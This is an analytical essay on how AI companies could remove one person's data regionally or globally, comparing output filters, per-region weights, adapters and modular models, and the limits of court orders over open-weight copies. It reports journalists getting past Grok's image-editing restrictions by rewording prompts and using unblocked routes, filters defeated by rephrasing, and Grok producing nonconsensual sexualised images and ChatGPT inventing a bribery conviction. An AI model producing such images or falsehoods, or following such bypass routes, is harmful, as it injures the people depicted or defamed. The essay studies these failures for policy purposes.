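A company that must hide the Lyon man's conviction only in France can estimate which country the user is in for each request and treat users in France differently, so it doesn't need a model that forgets only in French. It could do this with an output filter, a separate set of weights for France, an adapter (a small add-on to the shared weights), or a model built in parts so that one part can be left out.

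| Design | What happens to a request from France | Do the weights that answer still contain the conviction? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The shared model answers, and a check takes out the conviction | Yes | Checking every answer |
| Regional weights | A separate French version answers | Not if retraining or unlearning worked | Running and testing each version |
| Adapter | The shared model answers with an add-on attached or detached | Depends on what the add-on holds | Training and testing each add-on |
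| Removable part | The shared model answers with one part switched off | Not if the other parts never learned it | Building the model in parts |

### Finding out where the user is

All four designs depend on the same estimate of the user's country and share its errors. As with search results, users can get around an IP address check with a VPN. A landlord from Lyon who looks the man up during a trip to Geneva gets the full answer, while a visitor to France from Montreal gets the French one. The company could instead use the country the user gave when registering an account. That would solve the problem for travellers and most VPN users, but people can give a false country, and some chatbots don't require an account.

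Locating users is harder when they reach the model through a business customer. Suppose a firm in Montreal uses the model to build a tool for vetting job applicants and sells the tool to an employer in Paris. The employer's question reaches the developer from the firm's server in Canada, so it appears to be a Canadian request. The developer could require its customers by contract to pass on each user's country, but it would have to trust them to do so correctly.

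### Filters that depend on location

A simple location-based filter holds a list of names, forbidden facts and countries. If a request comes from France and the answer links the man's name to fraud, the filter withholds the answer or removes the part that makes the link. A more complex filter uses a second AI model to check whether the answer reveals the conviction. The company adds an entry to the list for each new order and deletes it if the order is lifted.

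A filter can also act after the chatbot has searched the web, so it can catch a conviction from a newspaper's site. The other three designs can't do this alone. But the shared weights still contain the conviction, and rewording can defeat the filter. For example, a user who asks what happened to the treasurer of a certain Lyon sports club may get an answer that reveals the conviction without naming him.

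The best-known attempt to limit an AI function by country involves Grok's image editing. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and have it produce an image of that person undressed. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), people made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images this way.

In mid-January 2026, X announced two restrictions in a statement quoted by DW. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. X would also geoblock the generation of such images on its platform "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". It did not list the jurisdictions, but TechSpot reports that the UK was one of them. As Quartz points out, Grok's behavior now depended partly on the user's IP address.

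Journalists got past the restrictions almost at once. By the next morning, according to PBS, the Associated Press had found that free users could still reach the editing tool through a button on X and on Grok's separate website. Matthews (2026) notes that X's announcement did not mention that website. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* describes tests on that website in which free accounts in both the UK and the US removed clothing from photos. Quartz reports that Grok might refuse a request for a bikini but sometimes accepted one for "revealing summerwear".

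Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a larger test by nine reporters. According to Gairola's *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (2026), they were in the US and the UK and uploaded clothed photos of themselves or colleagues. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) later that month. According to Android Headlines, it was unclear whether an update or chance explained the fall. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly identical prompts.

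These tests don't measure how well the geoblock itself worked, because several used routes that X's announcement hadn't covered and the Reuters totals combine British and American testers. A proper test would send the same prompts through the same product from inside and outside a blocked country. The journalists did establish that a company has to apply a geoblock to every product that uses the model. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that WIRED had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly.

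Officials still accepted the measures fairly readily. Ofcom welcomed them, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis.

An order that protects a country's residents is harder to satisfy with a geoblock. On 26 March 2026 an Amsterdam court prohibited the use of Grok to undress Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the penalty as €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. If xAI blocked only users in the Netherlands, someone in Chicago could still use Grok to make a nude image of a woman who lives in Utrecht. Offlimits (2026), the Dutch organisation that brought the case, concludes that the function may no longer be offered anywhere in the world, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives.

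That reading comes from the winning side, but it makes sense. Clearview was in a similar position when it said it couldn't tell which faces came from British Columbia. The Lyon man avoids that problem by giving the company his name.

### A worldwide filter after a local complaint

OpenAI had earlier filtered names for users generally, rather than in one country. In late 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it came to certain names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six, including David Mayer, the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. An account in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. When 404 Media tested three of the names, typing one anywhere in a prompt triggered the error, even mid-conversation.

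ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. He threatened to sue in 2023, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false claim. A Techdirt reader noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after the threat. American journalists also encountered the block, so a complaint from Australia had changed what ChatGPT told people in the United States without a court order. OpenAI probably found one filter for everybody simpler than a filter for Australia alone.

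The filter blocked Hood's name and not just the false claim, so anyone who asked about a different Brian Hood got the same error. Willison (2024) notes that it affected only the consumer versions of ChatGPT and not the API, which businesses use to build their own products on OpenAI's models. A filter like this would have hidden the Lyon man's conviction from ChatGPT users in Canada but not from an employer in Lyon whose recruitment software used the API.

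OpenAI now has a form for such requests, described in its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. People with or without an account can use it to ask OpenAI to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. They must prove their identity and provide links to chats that contain the information. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. For criminal convictions, it considers how much time has passed and whether the public still has an interest in the information, so the Lyon man would have a reasonable case.

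The page doesn't specify in which countries a removal takes effect. It states that removing information "prevents it from appearing in ChatGPT responses", which, read literally, covers every ChatGPT user. According to BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT*, the form usually asks for the person's country of residence, but OpenAI may use the answer to decide which privacy law applies rather than where to remove the information. The page refers only to ChatGPT, so it's also unclear whether a removal reaches products that other businesses build on the same models. According to the page, ChatGPT may also search the web, which can bring personal information into a response.

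### A separate model for each region

If a court orders changes to the weights themselves, the company could make a second version of the model, by retraining or unlearning, and send requests from France to it. Requests from other countries would still go to the original model, which would contain the conviction.

The number of versions can grow quickly. Suppose there are *n* orders and the company divides the world into *R* regions. In each region, each order either applies or doesn't, which gives 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^*n* possible combinations. But a region needs only one version, so the company never needs more than one per region:

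versions needed ≤ the smaller of 2^*n* and *R*

With three orders and 150 countries, the company needs at most eight versions. Ten orders allow 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of countries, so the limit is 150. The real number is often much lower. If each of the ten orders applies in just one country, the company needs at most eleven versions, one for each affected country and one for everywhere else. If courts followed the European delisting judgment and treated the EU as one region, the 27 member states would share a version and the limit would fall from 150 to 124.

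The figures in this paragraph are illustrative. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). A full set of 150 versions takes up 300 TB, which a large AI company could easily store. Running them costs more, because the weights must be held in the memory of the chips that produce the answers. If each chip holds 200 gigabytes (GB), one version needs at least ten chips and 150 versions need at least 1,500. Most of the chips serving countries with few users would be idle much of the time.

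Testing may cost more than storage. If the company sends 10,000 prompts to each version, it has 1.5 million answers to assess, and having people review one in a hundred would mean 15,000 reviews. It would have to repeat the work for each new model it released. It couldn't safely reduce the work by testing the French version only in French, because information removed in one language can remain available in another.

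### Small add-ons to shared weights

An adapter avoids most of the duplication. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a layer's weights *W* alone and adds the product of two much smaller tables of numbers, *B* and *A*:

weights used = *W* + *BA*

An adapter with 0.1 per cent as many weights as the trillion-weight model would take up 2 GB. The company could store 150 of them in 300 GB, alongside one 2 TB copy of the shared model. Larger adapters would save less space, since one with 2 per cent as many weights would take up 40 GB. The company would also have to test each adapter as thoroughly as a full version of the model, because a small adapter can change the model's answers a great deal.

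A company can train an adapter to suppress the conviction and attach it only for users in France. *SPARE* (2026) uses a similar method for unlearning. It finds the weights that matter most to the information and trains an adapter that can alter only those. The shared weights still hold the conviction, and detaching the adapter brings it back, so legally this approach looks more like a filter than erasure.

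The company could also do the reverse and put the information in an adapter that it leaves off in France. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) developed this method for organisations that restrict who may see which data. In its example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital ask the same question about the cost of a cardiac visit. The system uses an adapter trained on patient records when it answers the cardiologist, but not when it answers the finance officer. The same mechanism would give regional removal if the system selected adapters by country instead of by job.

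To test it, they took about a million web pages from 21 websites and trained one adapter per site on top of an existing model. They then gave the model the first half of a page and measured how well it predicted the second half. Their measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so a low score suggests that it remembers the page. The table shows the scores with and without access to the adapter for the page's site, and before and after they retrained an adapter with the page left out.

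| Base model | Adapter available | Adapter withheld | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

Removing a page meant retraining only the adapter trained on it, which took up to 80 times less work than fine-tuning on the whole collection. A company could keep both the original adapter and one retrained without the trial reports, and use the retrained one in France.

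The guarantee covers only what the adapter learned. Falcon and the other base models had already been trained on large amounts of text. If that text included a report of the man's trial, changing an adapter wouldn't remove what the model learned from it. Combining adapters also worked badly. With Gemma, perplexity rose from 3.1 with one adapter to 588 with two and 1,456 with three. This is a problem if a country has several orders in force and each needs its own adapter.

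### Models built in parts

Some researchers build the separation into the model itself. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Normally the developer trains all the experts together, and knowledge spreads among them. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained them separately. They started with a model of seven billion weights trained on public text and froze it. Then, for each of seven other collections, such as news, code and Reddit posts, they trained one new expert beside it. Because the shared weights never changed, only the news expert learned from the news collection.

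The operator can leave out the news by removing that expert and its entry in the router, without further training. When Shi and colleagues did this, the model got worse at writing news articles, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. In the Lyon case, if one expert were trained on French court reporting, the company could switch it off for users in France and keep it on for users in Canada.

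But removing an expert removes only what the model learned from one collection, and the same fact may appear elsewhere. If a blog in the public text also mentioned the conviction, the shared weights could still contain it. The design also takes more computation to run. A version with three experts active at once needed 2.5 times as much per answer as an ordinary model with seven billion weights.

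Shi and colleagues also tested whether training text could be extracted from an expert. They gave the model the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and tried to make it continue each one. With the mathematics expert in place, they recovered 0.7 per cent of the documents. A model that wasn't trained on the collection still produced 0.1 per cent, apparently because some openings allow only one likely continuation. So if a chatbot occasionally produces a sentence that a court has ordered removed, that doesn't prove the company failed to remove it.

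In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) attached a small module for each sensitive subject to one large core. Labels on the training text determined which module each passage updated. They tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, so one training run provides every version that four orders could require. The results came close to those of five separately trained models, with a fifth of the training compute. Adapters did about as well when used one at a time but, unlike the modules, generally got worse when combined.

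This method is less strict than FlexOlmo's about what stays in the core when a module is switched off. About half the time, passages on a sensitive subject updated the core as well as the module, which helped the model learn the subject. That may be fine for limiting access to virology, but with personal data, switching off the module would leave core weights that had been trained directly on the reports of the man's trial.

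Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let labelled text change only a small set of a model's weights, which they later set to zero. In one test they removed Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. The model lost its ability to use Spanish, whereas a French order would require a model that still works in French but can't produce one particular fact. In another test they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which took about 5 per cent more computation.

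The most useful result for removal orders concerns unlabelled text, because a developer will rarely find every page that mentions a person. When Shilov and colleagues left 144 million words and word fragments of Spanish unlabelled, the remaining weights learned only as much as an ordinary model would from about 965,000, or 0.7 per cent as many. Once the set-aside weights specialise in Spanish, they seem to absorb the unlabelled Spanish too. Two short news reports would probably not be enough to make any weights specialise in the Lyon man.

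These methods require the developer to decide before training what it may later want to remove, but the man's order will arrive after training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, avoid this problem by modifying mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. They add eight new experts to each layer and train the model further so that knowledge of a hazardous subject moves into them. Removing the new experts from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent (guessing would score 25) and its score on a general knowledge test from 80.1 to 77.2. Some of the hazardous knowledge stayed in the shared weights, so they also needed a light round of ordinary unlearning.

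Further training often brings back what unlearning suppressed. After such training on unrelated material, the score of a model treated with the unlearning method RMU rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, while the model with removable experts reached only 42.8 per cent. But those experts were attached during the further training and cut out afterwards. A business customer who fine-tunes the French version wouldn't have them, so the result doesn't establish that the conviction would stay out of the customer's model.

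A whole subject such as biology is also a much larger target than one man's conviction. Roland and colleagues mention work by Ghosal and colleagues that isolates many individual facts, though only at one model size. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights store a given person's details, so *LACUNA* (2026) writes the phone numbers and email addresses of invented people into known weights and tests whether unlearning methods find those weights.

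Confining the conviction to a removable part of the model could weaken a company's legal position. The CNIL lets a company use a filter when retraining would be disproportionate, but a company that can switch the part off can't claim it would need to retrain. Switching it off for everyone would also be easier than switching it off only for France, because the company wouldn't have to work out where users are. It would therefore have to justify regional removal by the interests of users in other countries, not by the difficulty of protecting the man worldwide.

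## Can an order reach copies of the weights that others hold?

The four designs in the previous section work only if the company under the order also handles the user's question. Anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer often doesn't handle users' questions. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms this for its Llama models. A French court could order Meta to publish a corrected version and stop offering the old one, but neither step would change the copies on other people's computers. Only the holders can change those, and they may be in dozens of countries.

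George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models, and American companies build on them. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. An employer in Lyon could therefore vet applicants with an American product that runs on Chinese weights, and the Chinese developer would not know.

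### What becomes of a downloaded copy

People who download weights often change them and publish the result. They may fine-tune the model on new data, combine its weights with another model's, or quantise it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. At four bits per weight, the trillion-weight model in the previous section would shrink from 2 TB to about 500 GB. None of these changes is meant to remove facts, so the Lyon man's conviction may well survive them.

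Other developers train a new model on the original model's answers. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, provided that anyone who distributes the new model puts "Llama" at the start of its name. The new model has its own weights, and training would add the conviction to them only if one of those answers mentioned it, which seems unlikely for a fact from two local news reports.

The CNIL has built a tool, Genmod, to trace how AI models derive from one another. CNIL's *AI* (2026), which announced a new version in August, explains that users can look up a model's ancestors and descendants. If one model has memorised someone's personal data, users can find others with Genmod that may have retained it. The tool relies on public data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the CNIL now updates it weekly.

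Genmod can't find private copies, and would probably miss models whose uploaders hide their origin. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes people who re-uploaded models that Civitai, another hosting site, had deleted. They gave the files names such as "Test model", and a separate website let users find them by the model's original name, old link or hash (a short code computed from a file's contents). Hosts can also use hashes to find and block exact copies, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned or quantised version would get through.

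### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In December 2023 Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that LAION-5B included links to suspected child sexual abuse images. Developers had used this public collection of more than five billion image links and captions to train image generators. LAION (2024), the nonprofit that made it, took down every copy it could reach and urged everyone else to delete or clean theirs. On 30 August 2024 it published a corrected edition without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and Thiel, though many of those links were probably already dead.

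The less strictly filtered of the new edition's two versions leaves out about 65 million entries, nearly all of them because LAION's filters flagged them as suspicious. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with this version and delete the entries that are missing from the new one. The illegal links are hard to pick out among the deleted entries because only about one in 29,000 is a suspect link.

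Corrected weights might reveal what the developer removed. Someone with both the old and corrected versions could ask each the same questions about many people and compare the answers, which might show that the Lyon man's data had been removed. Combining many people's removal requests in one update would make him harder to identify.

No figure seems to exist for how many people deleted their old copies of LAION-5B. In August 2024 LAION was still urging laboratories to switch to the cleaned version. Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models already trained on the old one.

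One of those models was Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022. Thiel had recommended in December 2023 that legitimate sites stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, when Runway, which had published it there, removed it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling the removal a "planned deprecation", though a researcher had recently asked the company why the model was still available.

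By the time the image generator was taken down, it was too late to recall the copies people had already downloaded. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) cites a count of more than six million downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month alone. The number of users was probably much lower, because one person's software may download the same file repeatedly. Civitai still offered the model and hundreds of derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

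Copies soon returned to Hugging Face as well. ZXC172's page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offers an "archival re-upload". DeepInfra, a cloud company, lists the model on its product page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, for customers who log in. After Microsoft removed its Mage-Flow image models from Hugging Face, converted versions also seem to have remained available from other uploaders, according to 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*.

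No court had ordered any of these removals, so hosts faced no penalty for leaving copies up. An order to the hosts might have removed copies from the best-known sites, but it would not have reached private copies.

### Whom could a court order to act?

| Who | What they could do about the conviction | What they could not change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish corrected weights and stop offering the old ones | Copies already downloaded |
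| Hosting site | Delete the file, or block downloads from France | Copies on other sites and private computers |
| Cloud company that runs the model | Filter answers or switch to the corrected weights | Copies running elsewhere |
| Business with its own copy | Filter answers, or alter or replace the weights | Everyone else's copies |

A hosting site can stop downloads of a file for everyone by deleting it. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders and an office in Paris, so a French court would have some power over it. Stokel-Walker also reports its purchase by Nvidia, which has far more to lose in Europe. The online discussion *Legal issue(s)* records an earlier dispute over the rights to Stable Diffusion 1.5, in which Hugging Face flagged the repository while it waited for a formal legal request and reserved the right to disable it. The company would probably obey an order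 that named a particular file.

Searching for unnamed copies is a much bigger job, and Hugging Face's record on moderation is not encouraging. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation. Stokel-Walker found that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others without safeguards. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

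EU law doesn't put the main responsibility on hosts either. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) treats a developer that uploads a general-purpose model as the model's provider, even if another company runs the site. The Act also gives people no right to erasure. Under the Digital Services Act, a host can become liable for a user's file if it knows the file is illegal and fails to act promptly. No court seems to have decided whether a file of weights is illegal because it contains one man's conviction.

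A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers receives the questions and can filter the answers, much as the developer of a closed model can. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Llama models and have large European businesses, so a French court could put real pressure on them. But if a customer only rents machines and loads its own weights, the cloud company may not know which model is running.

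The customer would then be the better target. A French recruitment firm with its own copy can alter or replace the weights as well as filter the answers. The man could sue the firm in France and enforce the judgment there, but he would have to find the firm first and then repeat the process for each other firm with a copy.

Private users are the hardest to reach with an order. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so it probably doesn't bind someone who runs the model at home out of curiosity. A landlord who uses it to check tenants has a weaker claim to that exemption.

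For the Lyon man, orders against the main hosts and cloud companies might be enough, because most landlords and recruiters will use a commercial product rather than find and run old weights. Such orders would be much less reassuring to someone targeted by determined abusers, who have a reason to keep the old copy.

### What regulators expect of later users

Under the European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models (EDPB 2024), a company that deploys a model someone else trained must make sure that its own use of personal data is lawful. It should check where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found that the developer broke the GDPR. After such a finding, the company can hardly claim that it didn't know about the violation. How thorough a check authorities expect depends partly on the risk to the people in the data.

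An order against a developer abroad can have some effect even if the developer ignores it. A developer in Beijing, for example, might have no staff or money in Europe. The AI Act normally requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but it exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. The GDPR has its own rule on representatives, but a developer determined to ignore French orders would probably ignore that too. The CNIL might never collect a fine, but it could alert every French company that used the model to its decision.

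The opinion is less helpful on requests from individuals. Its advice about earlier findings concerns models that a developer trained unlawfully, but the Lyon man might win erasure on narrower grounds. The board says Article 19 of the GDPR may require the developer to notify deployers of an erasure, but the board doesn't specify what a deployer must then do with its copy, or how quickly.

The CNIL wants developers to supply corrected versions and encourage people to delete old ones. It also recommends that organisations sharing training datasets provide access through an interface where possible, or at least log downloads, so that they know whom to notify. It suggests licence terms that oblige people who reuse a dataset to carry out erasures themselves. If the developer of a model relies on a filter, it should give deployers the means to apply it. For downloadable weights, that could mean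 publishing the filter alongside them, but anyone could leave it out.

Much of this advice depends on how developers and deployers should divide responsibility. In January 2026 the CNIL promised guidance on this, but none seems to have appeared.

All of these duties come from the GDPR, so an American firm that runs the old weights for American customers would usually have no legal reason to replace them. If the company serves the model itself, changing the weights could remove the conviction for users everywhere. But once others have downloaded the weights, the same order would mostly affect users in Europe, whatever scope the court intended.

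### Licences that exclude a region

A developer could also try to keep its model out of a region. Meta's policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 withhold the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the EU and companies based mainly there. The restriction doesn't affect text-only models such as Llama 3.3 70B, which ptrdvn asked about in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*. Tencent's licence for its video generator HunyuanVideo excludes the EU and the UK, according to the text Arunderan quotes in *Hunyuan License?*.

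When Llama 3.2 came out, Durner recorded in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face backed Meta's licence by blocking downloads from the EU. A host can therefore at least try to remove weights by region, but the block doesn't seem to work well. Commenters in MoonRide's discussion, *Why EXACTLY this model is not available in Europe?*, pointed out that a VPN gets around it and that others had re-uploaded the models without it. Forum comments are weak evidence, but the history of Stable Diffusion makes these easy to believe.

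Meta deliberately allows companies based outside the EU to sell Europeans products containing these models, as its FAQ explains. A Lyon resident working for an American company may also use the models directly for work, but not for personal purposes. The licence restricts who in Europe may use the weights directly, but it lets Europeans get answers from them through such products. If Meta applied the same terms to a text model that contained the Lyon man's conviction, his neighbours could still ask an American chatbot built on that model about him.

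A regional exclusion may do more to shift responsibility. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer is not the model's provider if it clearly excludes all distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products. A company that then brings the model into the EU in its own product becomes the provider instead. Meta's terms probably don't qualify, because they allow such products. A stricter licence might, but it wouldn't help the man much, because the model could still reach France through a smaller company and the developer would have fewer duties there. The guidelines concern only the AI Act, but a developer with no European office might also use the exclusion to argue that it doesn't offer services to people in the EU and so falls outside the GDPR.

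Licences could instead require users to switch to corrected weights. According to LexBlog, the CNIL recommends restrictive licences as one safeguard for open-source releases. But the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models depend on a licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute them, so a developer that required users to delete old versions might lose those exemptions. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, grants irrevocable rights, so a developer that has already released weights under it can't later add a duty to delete them. Even if a licence contained such a duty, the Lyon man would not be a party to it and would usually have to rely on the developer to enforce it.

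## Which scope should an order have, and how could countries coordinate?

A court must decide what to require of the companies it can reach, even though it cannot reach every downloaded copy of a model. Layered removal is a compromise between global and regional removal in which the company filters answers in one region by default and changes the model's weights only for content that nearly all countries forbid.

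### The case for global removal

The argument for worldwide orders is that reputational harm crosses borders. The Lyon man can lose a job because of what a model says about him to a user in Montreal, just as he can if the user is in Paris. The CNIL made a similar argument when it tried to make Google delist results worldwide, and Italy's Court of Cassation allows such orders in individual cases. Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union against a general duty to delist worldwide in the Google case, but he conceded that the approach had the appeal of being "radical, clear, simple and effective".

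With AI models, supporters can also argue that a company that keeps the old weights for Canada still holds the man's data. It would be weaker to argue that a company cannot use different weights in different countries, because the company can usually run two sets if it is willing to pay.

Regional orders also leave victims with the work of suing in other countries. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a Paris-based forum of governments, companies and civil society groups, records the argument in *Geographic Scope of Content Restrictions* (2022) that victims should not have to bring parallel cases in many countries when these are "almost certain to yield the same legal result". This is persuasive for a victim who would win nearly everywhere, but much less so for the Lyon man, who would probably lose in the United States.

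The main danger is censorship. If a French court may decide what a chatbot tells Canadians, a court in a country that punishes criticism of its rulers can claim the same power. Szpunar warned of a "race to the bottom", in which other countries respond to Europe's worldwide orders with their own. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, raised a similar concern. Its *GNI Statement on Domestic Cases Asserting Global Internet Jurisdiction* (2020) argued that the Court of Justice had paid too little attention to the risks of letting European authorities claim power over content elsewhere.

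Supporters can reply that only countries with fair courts and strong protection for free expression should have this power, and the 2022 brief sets a similar condition. But nobody has the authority to decide which countries qualify, so in practice the company would decide, partly based on its revenue. Authoritarian governments don't need a French precedent to issue worldwide orders, but the precedent would deprive companies of their simplest reply, that they follow each country's law in that country.

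### The case for regional removal

Countries balance privacy against free expression differently, and Canadians have no vote on French law. Wrigley and Klinefelter (2021) explain in *Google LLC v. CNIL* that even within the EU, Article 85 of the GDPR leaves each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, so an erasure request may succeed in one state and fail in another. Since the EU lets its own members strike different balances, it is hard to see why one of them should impose its balance on Canada.

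Regional removal also limits the damage from mistaken orders. If a French court wrongly orders a company to hide something the public ought to know, people in Switzerland can still read it, and a journalist who compares Swiss and French answers can find out what is missing. If the company instead removes the information from its only set of weights, the journalist has no other answer to compare.

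The Court of Justice took the regional position on delisting, with the EU as the region, and Justice Kennett took a similar view in the Australian case about the stabbing video. Svantesson is more moderate, accepting that worldwide orders may sometimes be justified but not as the default.

The obvious objection to regional removal is that readers elsewhere can still learn of the man's conviction and that, if the company uses a filter, the conviction stays in the weights. A new owner may switch the filter off, and anyone who steals the weights gets them without it. VPNs are probably a smaller problem, since few landlords in Lyon are likely to use one to check on a tenant. Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Cross-border Content Moderation* (2021), a set of guidelines for platforms and authorities, observes that most internet users don't use tools to get around blocks and that the rest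 do so only occasionally, though it gives no figures.

Regional filters leave the data in the model's weights, and that objection is harder to dismiss. The CNIL accepts a filter only where retraining would be disproportionate, so a company could not always rely on regional filters.

### The case for layered removal

The 2021 guidelines contain the basis for a compromise. When a post breaks a country's law, the platform should by default restrict it only in that country, for example by geoblocking. It should remove the post worldwide only in exceptional cases, and mainly where countries largely agree that such content is illegal. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network distinguishes four levels of agreement:

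- All countries treat the content as illegal and draw the line in much the same place, as with child sexual abuse material.
- All countries treat it as illegal but draw the line in different places, as with defamation.
- Only some countries treat it as illegal, but others accept that they may do so at home, as with Holocaust denial.
- Some countries forbid it, while others think no country should, as with laws against certain sexual orientations.

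According to the 2022 brief, there seems to be general agreement that worldwide restriction can be justified at the top level. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network adds that where a group of countries has harmonised its law, a restriction may cover all of those countries but no others. Its example is the right to be forgotten in the EU, which closely matches the Lyon man's case.

These documents concern posts and need some adaptation to apply to models. Layered removal treats changing the weights as the counterpart of worldwide removal, but this merges two separate decisions. Who should lose access to the content depends partly on how much countries agree. Whether to change the weights depends more on how much harm a single leaked answer would do and whether other people will get copies of the weights. A filter that covers every user is an option between a regional filter and new weights,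 and it takes less work than changing the weights.

The compromise has a legal weakness, because a person's right to erasure under the GDPR does not depend on whether other countries forbid the information. If the weights contain the Lyon man's data, he may be entitled to have it erased even though Americans are free to repeat it.

Countries can also agree less than they appear to, as X's evidence about American law in the British Columbia case suggests. The 2022 brief acknowledges that it is difficult to judge case by case whether countries agree, because no international process exists for it.

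### Three cases compared

The differences between these approaches are clearer when the Lyon case is set beside two others, both imaginary.

In the first, a man posts a nude photograph of his former partner without her consent. A company trains an image generator on it, and the generator produces a close copy whenever a user types her name. She gets a removal order in her own country.

In the second, foreign newspapers accurately report that a government minister took bribes. A court in the minister's country orders a chatbot's developer to suppress the story.

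| Approach | Lyon man's conviction | Intimate image | Minister's bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Hidden from everyone | Blocked for everyone | Hidden from everyone |
| Regional | Hidden in the EU | Blocked in her country or region | Hidden from the minister's own voters |
| Layered | Filter in the EU | Filter for everyone, and changed weights | At most, a filter in the minister's country |

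The recruiter in Montreal would still learn about the Lyon man's conviction under either the regional or the layered approach. Only global removal would fully protect him, but it would also hide accurate information from people whose law may entitle them to it. A court could add only Canada to the filter if he proved he was applying for jobs there, but it would still have to explain why French law should decide what Canadians read.

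The intimate image is the best case for a worldwide order. If the company blocks the image only in the woman's country, her former partner can ask a friend abroad to generate it and send it back. Getting past the block once is enough to do the damage, because the user then has a file to share. By contrast, someone who gets past a filter on the Lyon man's conviction learns something a newspaper already reports. Blocking the image everywhere would also do little to limit public debate. These are good reasons to change the weights as well as filter the outputs, especially if the developer plans to publish the model.

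It is less certain that her case passes the test of near-universal prohibition. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery* (2026) has 61 signatories, which suggests wide concern. *International Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on Privacy Risks*, a summary by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), reports that the statement calls for effective ways to request the removal of harmful content and for rapid responses. Signing it does not show that the signatories' laws are identical. On a strict reading of the test, intimate images belong with defamation at the second level, where countries draw the line in different places, and she would get only a regional filter. A sensible version of the test would be whether most countries would prohibit this particular picture, not whether their statutes match.

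In the minister's case, a general rule of global removal gives the worst result, because one court could hide a true story about corruption from the whole world. European law would probably prevent this in France, since a person's role in public life counts against erasure. But that safeguard works only if the court applies it honestly, so a rule about territorial scope also has to allow for bad orders.

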